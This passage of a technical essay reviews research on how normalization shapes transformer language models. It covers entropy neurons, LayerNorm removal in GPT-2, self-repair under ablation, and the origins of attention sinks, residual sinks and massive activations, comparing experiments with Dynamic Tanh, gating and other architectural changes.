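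The results for the other model sizes are less clear. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the retrained model with LayerNorm gave it the same average entropy as the model without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06, almost as much as before the ablation. Disabling the neurons could therefore explain why GPT-2 Small is more confident without LayerNorm, but not most of the increase in its loss. In GPT-2 XL, removing LayerNorm raised the calibration error only from 0.022 to 0.025. Baroni and colleagues also report that ablating the top three neurons in the original GPT-2 XL changed its confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

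These results make it unlikely that GPT-2 models need entropy neurons for good predictions. The original models may still use them, since the rest of the network could have compensated during the additional training. Because Baroni and colleagues removed every LayerNorm, the small drop in performance could also come from removing the earlier ones. A more specific test would make only the final denominator constant, retrain the model, and then multiply all its logits by the single factor that gives the best calibration. If the model were still less well calibrated than one with a normal denominator, that would show that adjusting confidence separately for each token has a measurable benefit.

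### When researchers treat the denominator as constant

Direct logit attribution estimates how much one part of a model contributed to a logit by multiplying the part's output by the unembedding matrix and dividing by the original σ. The contributions are additive, but the method ignores the part's own effect on σ, so it misses most of what an entropy neuron does.

The error can be large for attention heads too. Baroni and colleagues subtracted each head's output from the final vector and compared the actual change in the correct token's logit with the method's estimate. In the original GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49 percent of the average actual change. In the version without LayerNorm, the error was zero because the divisor is constant.

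Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what would happen if researchers replaced some of a model's activity with activity from another input. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small left the method's errors about the same, so other nonlinear operations in the network probably cause most of them, although many had blamed LayerNorm.

The changing denominator also explains part of self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when one is ablated. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that this often happens when an attention layer is ablated and another layer compensates. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads in models from several families. Rushing and Nanda ablated each head by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. If the head had directly added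 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowered the logit by only 0.2, they counted the remaining 0.3 as self-repair.

LayerNorm can cause self-repair even if no later layer responds. Let *S* and *S′* be the scale of the final vector before and after the ablation, *z* the original logit, and ΔDE the change in the head's direct effect. If nothing but the normalization comes after the head, the logit changes by

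$$\Delta z=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the scale so that *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term is then 0.20 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.31 because the smaller denominator amplifies the other components' contributions.

The scale usually shrinks because heads that promote the correct token tend to write in the same direction as other components. For one head in Pythia 160M, the scale fell on 91 percent of the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects. When Rushing and Nanda set the head's output to zero instead, the scale fell on all of these tokens. On average over many layers, LayerNorm compensated for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication, partly because they clipped values to between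 0 and 100 percent. They also describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Rushing and Nanda consider this part of self-repair a side effect of the mathematics, not something the models learned to do. Any component that lengthens the final vector weakens the others, and removing it strengthens them again. Entropy neurons differ because training has aligned them with the few directions where changing the vector's length has almost no other effect.

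Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing LayerNorm during ablations, or not setting outputs to zero, to avoid such side effects. But an experimenter who always freezes LayerNorm's denominator would conclude that entropy neurons do almost nothing.

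## Why do language models grow attention sinks and outlier dimensions?

Entropy neurons act on only one of a language model's denominators, the last one before the output. There is another before almost every layer and one in every attention head, and after training many of them contain very large terms. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that draws most of the attention in many heads while contributing little to their output. A massive activation is an extreme value, often in the thousands, that a few tokens have in a few dimensions of the residual stream. These are usually the same tokens as the attention sinks. A residual sink is a fixed dimension of the residual stream whose value is very large for almost every token.

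Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, propose that attention sinks and residual sinks both serve to shrink the other values that share their denominator. They first looked for outliers in four open models and found all three kinds in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. In Qwen3-235B, for example, the first token's values in dimensions 1806 and 1423 exceeded 1,000, and dimension 1423 was also large for most other tokens.

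The other two models have attention layers designed to make attention sinks unnecessary. Qwen3-Next multiplies the output of its attention by learned gates, and GPT-OSS adds a learned term to each softmax denominator. Neither model had massive activations. Attention sinks on real tokens were weak in Qwen3-Next and absent in GPT-OSS. Both models still had residual sinks, so these need a separate explanation.

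### One large entry in a denominator

Suppose an attention head gives two earlier tokens a score of 0 each. Softmax gives each of them a weight of 0.5. Adding a sink with a score of 4 raises softmax's denominator from 2 to 56.6, because e⁴ is about 54.6, and the combined weight of the two tokens falls from 1 to 0.035. The head's output is a weighted sum of vectors called values, one for each token. If the sink's value is close to zero, the output keeps its direction but shrinks to about 3.5 percent of its original length. A sink with a score of 2 would shrink it to 21 percent.

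In RMSNorm, the large number is an entry of the vector instead of a token. A vector of five entries of 1 has a root mean square of 1 and comes out unchanged. If one entry is 10, the root mean square is 4.56, and the other four entries come out as 0.22 instead of 1. The outlier comes out as 2.19 and would dominate the next layer unless the learned gain for its dimension is very small.

Qiu and colleagues derive a general bound. Let *r* be the outlier's size divided by the length of the whole vector, γ_max the largest gain, and *a*γ_max an upper limit on the outlier's own gain. Then

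$$\text{RMS of the output}\;\le\;\gamma_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+a^2r^2}$$

If *a* is negligible and the other gains are 1, the output in the example has a root mean square of 0.20. Raising the outlier from 10 to 20 halves this to 0.10. Without an outlier, RMSNorm with gains of 1 gives every vector a root mean square of 1, so the outlier lets the network vary the output's scale, which the division would otherwise fix.

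The normalization equation shows what kind of freedom this is. If the outlier has the same value *c* for every token, then each ordinary entry becomes

$$y_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon+\frac{c^2}{d}+\frac1d\sum_{j\ne\text{sink}}x_j^2}}$$

The outlier adds to the constant in RMSNorm's denominator, which is otherwise negligible, unlike the constant in V1. With the outlier held at 10, doubling the four ordinary entries raises their outputs from 0.22 to 0.42, so the layer's output still reflects the strength of its input. Ren and colleagues found that a sizable constant greatly improved layer normalization in a small image classifier, and a residual sink could supply such a constant in a language model designed without one.

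### Removing the outliers

To test whether models need the outliers, Qiu and colleagues trained a series of language models with about 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens each. They replaced RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh, which treats every entry separately:

$$\text{DyT}(x_i)=\gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+\beta_i$$

In models without a shared denominator, an entry of 10 has no effect on its neighbors. Other models kept RMSNorm but had their residual stream clipped, which capped every activation at a fixed limit. Three other changes were meant to make outliers unnecessary. Gated attention multiplies the attention output by learned gates that depend on the input. PreAffine multiplies each dimension by a learned factor just before RMSNorm. GatedNorm multiplies each output of RMSNorm by a number between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the normalized vector.

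| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard, clipped at 100 or 10 | – | Training diverged |
| Dynamic Tanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, Dynamic Tanh | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated attention, Dynamic Tanh with gates | 53 | 1.969 |
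| Gated attention, PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Dynamic Tanh eliminated the extreme values but raised the loss by 0.252 over the standard model, which means the geometric mean probability of the actual next token was about 22 percent lower. The paper says it makes the same comparison but gives the gap as 0.259, which is the difference from the model with gated attention. Its other stated gaps match the losses.

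Clipping at a limit of 100 made training diverge when attention had no gates, but once gates were added, even a limit of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. This suggests that clipping is harmful mainly because it disrupts attention sinks. Clipping may also interfere with training directly, since a clipped entry normally passes no gradient back to earlier layers.

PreAffine shows that the large number has to be in the denominator but doesn't have to be in the residual stream. The model can keep an ordinary value in the stream, amplify it just before the division, and shrink it afterward. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, the factor applied to dimension 1326 before RMSNorm reached 7.19, while the gain after it was only 0.06.

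The same model without PreAffine had a residual sink in dimension 304, and the RMSNorm gain for that dimension fell as low as 0.004, while most others stayed close to 1. A gain of 0.004 would reduce an entry of 1,000 to 4. Attention sinks likewise tend to have small value vectors. The outliers therefore contribute little directly, but this doesn't show that they formed because of rescaling. If a dimension became large for some other reason, training would still have to reduce its gain to keep it from dominating the rest.

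Adding gates tests more directly whether the outliers exist to rescale, because a model with another way to rescale should not need them. GatedNorm removed the prominent residual sink from the 24.6-billion-parameter model, and the most extreme RMSNorm gain became 0.73. A single gate for the whole vector reduced residual sinks about as much as separate gates for each dimension. This supports the rescaling hypothesis, because an outlier also scales all the other entries by one common factor. But the single gate hardly improved the loss, so GatedNorm's better performance probably comes from scaling each dimension separately, not from the absence of outliers.

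Another test changed the feed-forward layers, which use SwiGLU in the standard model. SwiGLU multiplies two weighted sums of the input after passing one of them through a function with no upper limit. Replacing that function with a sigmoid, which never exceeds 1, lowered the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. In models with gated attention, the same replacement lowered the loss by 0.002, so restricting outliers did harm only in the model without gated attention.

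Most of these differences are only a few thousandths, and Qiu and colleagues report a single loss for each configuration, so some could be due to chance. The results from larger models are more convincing. Both versions of the 24.6-billion-parameter model used gated attention, and adding GatedNorm raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8. GatedNorm also lost less accuracy when the researchers stored weights and activations with only 4 bits each, which leaves little precision for ordinary values when there are large outliers. PreAffine lost the most accuracy, presumably because it still creates outliers just before the division.

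The idea also has a precedent in image generation. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work on StyleGAN, which traced outliers in the generator's intermediate layers to normalization and concluded that the outliers scaled the signal. They did not investigate why a language model needs to rescale its activity.

### From a spike to a sink

The rescaling hypothesis doesn't explain why the first token in particular has such extreme values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced these values through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers add them to the residual stream, later layers leave them nearly unchanged, and one or a few layers near the end cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the extreme values appear in the second layer's feed-forward block. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that attention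 to the first token and the length of that token's vector both rise sharply at around layer 2 of the same model.

The SwiGLU in these early layers can act as a squaring device. For a few output dimensions, the two weighted sums that it multiplies have nearly the same weights, so that dimension *k* receives approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

where *h* is the token's normalized vector, *s* is a direction that all these dimensions share, and λ_k is unusually large in size. A vector that aligns twice as well with *s* gets four times the output. Because the dimensions share *s*, they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

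The first token aligns with this direction because it can attend only to itself. Each attention layer therefore applies the same linear operation to it, whatever text follows. When Sun and colleagues put nearly every vocabulary item of seven models in the first position, at least 98 percent of each model's items produced massive activations there. Periods and line breaks can produce them too, because in some early heads these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

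RMSNorm then turns the spike into a sink. A few huge entries dominate the denominator and shrink all the others to almost nothing, so every spiking token ends up with nearly the same normalized vector. An attention head scores a token by comparing its key, a vector computed from this normalized input, with the attending token's query. Since the spiking tokens have nearly constant keys, a head can easily learn to give them high scores for many different queries, which helps them dominate the softmax denominator.

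To find out which of these steps are necessary, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, and the sink ratio, roughly the share of attention heads with a sink:

| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| RMSNorm added after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
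| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| One input-dependent gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One fixed gate per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Massive activations are evidently not necessary for attention sinks. Sinks were about as common when an extra RMSNorm limited the size of what each block added to the residual stream, and more common with Dynamic Tanh. Training only on predictions with a long context made the largest activation ten times larger but sinks rarer. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two usually occur together because of how designers arrange normalization, and that a model can perform well without either.

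This contradicts the broader claim by Qiu and colleagues that outlier-driven rescaling is essential for training, but not all of their findings. Sun and colleagues did not measure residual sinks separately, so the absence of massive activations doesn't rule out persistently large dimensions. Sun and colleagues' input-dependent gates removed attention sinks without hurting performance, as the rescaling hypothesis predicts. The two groups do disagree about Dynamic Tanh.

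### Do transformers need normalization layers?

*Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dynamic Tanh and reported that transformers train well with it in place of normalization layers. Sun and colleagues got a similar result, with perplexity 1 percent lower than in the standard model. The two papers share two authors, Jiachen Zhu and Yann LeCun, so Sun and colleagues' result is not an independent replication. Qiu and colleagues measured a loss that corresponds to a perplexity 29 percent higher.

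The learning rate may explain much of the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at a learning rate of 0.0043. They tried four lower or similar rates for Dynamic Tanh, and it converged only at the lowest, 0.0005. Sun and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0003. RMSNorm's advantage may be that it allows a higher learning rate, in which case it would matter little at a low one. The two groups also used different data and model sizes. Training Qiu and colleagues' standard model at 0.0005 would show how much of the gap comes from the learning rate alone.

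Gates made Dynamic Tanh work much better in Qiu and colleagues' own experiments. With gated attention, training was stable even at the standard learning rate, and the gap to the corresponding RMSNorm model fell to 0.084. Adding gates after each Dynamic Tanh as well reduced the gap to 0.018. Gates could therefore replace most of what RMSNorm contributed in this setting too.

A transformer that uses Dynamic Tanh still divides in the softmax of every attention head. Dynamic Tanh also limits each entry separately, much as a maximum firing rate limits a neuron that belongs to no normalization pool. These results suggest that a language model can do without pooled division between its layers if something else keeps activity in range, but they don't show whether it can do without division in attention.

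Qiu and colleagues also trained a model with linear attention, which doesn't divide when it combines information from different tokens. Its loss was 1.933, lower than the standard model's 1.964, and it had residual sinks but no massive activations. They classify its attention as having no rescaling mechanism, but the design they cite for it, gated delta networks, has gates. The result therefore shows that a model can do without softmax, but not that it can do without rescaling.

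### A way to do nothing

The oldest of the leading explanations for attention sinks is that they let a head do nothing. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, but it can avoid an unwanted output by giving nearly all the weight to a token whose value is close to zero. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, compares this explanation with its rivals and collects the experiments that bear on each.

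Under certain conditions, a head has no other way to be silent. Suppose that the values of all the ordinary tokens extend at least *c*₁ in some common direction, so they cannot cancel, and that one token has a value no longer than *c*₀. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, show that if the output is no longer than δ, which must be less than *c*₁, the weight on this one token must be at least

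$$\frac{c_1-\delta}{c_0+c_1}$$

With *c*₁ = 1, *c*₀ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.86. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) prove a related equivalence in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*. Under conditions they checked in trained language models, a head outputs zero for some tokens if and only if those tokens attend to a sink.

If the sum-to-one rule causes sinks, relaxing it should remove them. One method adds 1 to the softmax denominator:

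$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Two tokens with scores of −4 then get a combined weight of 0.035, the same as in the earlier example, where their scores were 0 and the sink's was 4. But now no real token has to act as the sink. In one study that Su and colleagues describe, this change reduced attention to the first token from 65 percent to 3.3 percent. Sinks also did not emerge with sigmoid attention, which converts each score into a weight separately.

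Luo and colleagues examined the opposite change, a design with a second softmax that distributes weight over the model's earlier layers, which adds another set of weights that must sum to 1. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, attention sinks became stronger and the largest activation rose from less than 5 to 28. Adding 1 to both softmax denominators and giving less weight to layers whose heads were mostly inactive reduced the largest activations by an average of 82 percent across three models.

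These experiments suggest that the softmax denominator is involved in attention sinks, but they don't show whether sinks serve to switch heads off or to rescale their output. A strong sink silences a head by scaling its output almost to zero, and a weaker one would scale it down only partway. The two explanations therefore differ mainly in whether intermediate amounts of suppression are useful. One could test this by restricting each gate to fully open or fully closed. If sinks serve only to switch heads off, these gates should remove sinks as effectively as continuous ones.

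Another account is that a sink acts as a fixed bias. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that sinks add nearly the same vector to the attention output of every token. When the researchers trained a GPT-2 model with an additional learned key and value in each attention head, massive activations and attention sinks disappeared. But a fixed bias cannot be the whole explanation. In the models of Sun and colleagues, fixed gates left most sinks in place, whereas gates that depended on the current token's representation removed them. The GPT-2 result is compatible with this because the additional key is fixed but its score also depends on the query, so its attention weight can vary from token to token.

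### Protection against mixing

Barbero and colleagues (2025) propose that sinks prevent attention from mixing tokens too much. Each head adds information from earlier tokens to the current one, so after many layers the tokens' vectors could all become alike. A sink slows this by diverting attention from the real tokens. In Su and colleagues' account of the evidence, changing one token's input affects other tokens less when the text begins with a sink.

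Súkeník and colleagues tested whether spreading attention more evenly makes vectors more alike, since the weights that a head applies to the values could in principle counteract the mixing. In four trained language models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, they varied each head's attention pattern from one where every token attends only to itself to one where it attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. In most heads, more even attention made the vectors more similar, so avoiding even attention does protect against mixing.

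But a head can also avoid mixing if each token attends to itself, so a sink is only one of several solutions. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, under a wide range of conditions, a sink requires smaller weights than having each token attend to itself, so weight decay should favor sinks. When Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay, the sink ratio fell from 46 to 34 percent. This fits the argument, but perplexity also got worse, and several other poor training settings made sinks rarer too.

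Context length is harder for this account to explain. A longer text has more tokens to mix, so it should need at least as much protection from mixing. However, sinks became rare when Sun and colleagues trained models only on predictions with at least 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of context. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when only nearby ones are useful, which is rarely necessary if every training prediction benefits from a long context. The models may also have prevented mixing in some other way, which the experiment can't rule out because it didn't measure how similar their vectors became.

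### How much depends on architecture?

The first token's position explains why it becomes the sink but not why the model needs one. In a language model, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. Models without this restriction have sinks elsewhere. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studied image generators in which all positions can attend to one another, and found that the sink moved during generation. Suppressing sinks did not worsen the match between images and their descriptions, though it did change how the images looked.

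Some sinks also carry information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sinks with negligible values from sinks with values of ordinary size in vision transformers. Setting the negligible values to zero barely changed the network's final representations, but replacing them with ordinary values disrupted those representations. For the second kind, removing the sink's contribution was disruptive. These sinks broadcast nearly the same vector to many positions, so they contribute to the numerator as well as the denominator. Adding gates eliminated the sinks with negligible values but made broadcasting sinks more common. A high attention weight alone therefore doesn't show that a sink's role is to rescale.

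Experiments on already trained models can also exaggerate how necessary sinks are. Su and colleagues describe a model whose feed-forward layers are divided into 6,144 separate networks, called experts. Removing three experts that produced extreme activations eliminated the attention sinks and made the model produce repetitive, uninformative text. This shows that the trained model depended on its outliers. A model trained without them from the start could still perform well, as Sun and colleagues' models did.

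### A learned constant instead of a learned pool

Sinks can be a clear case of a network learning to use a built-in normalization, because training produces large entries that control denominators the designers supplied. This use differs from the one in the sensory theories. In a Gaussian scale mixture, the denominator estimates the scale of the current input, so it should roughly double when a strong input doubles. A residual sink is large for almost every token, regardless of the text, so it can carry little information about that scale.

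A constant outlier also makes the denominator less sensitive to the rest of the input. In the example with an outlier of 10, doubling the four ordinary entries raises the root mean square by only about 6 percent, from 4.56 to 4.82. RMSNorm then acts more like multiplication by a fixed number than like contrast gain control. This may partly explain why Baroni and colleagues could replace every LayerNorm denominator in GPT-2 with a constant with so little loss in performance, although they had to retrain the models.

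Attention sinks are less constant in their effect. The sink's key hardly changes, but each query determines how much weight the sink draws, so the softmax denominator depends on the input. Only gates that can vary in a similar way can replace the sink. The denominator reflects how useful a head's output would be for the current token, whereas the sensory theories predict that it reflects how strong the input is.

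Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model can also adjust its residual sinks to change the length of a vector, but they don't test whether it does this from token to token. One could test this by replacing the sink dimension's value with its average for each layer, but only in RMSNorm's denominator. If the loss stayed the same, the residual sink would be only a learned constant. If the loss rose, one could then check whether the original values varied with the magnitude of the other entries, as they would have to if the model were estimating scale.
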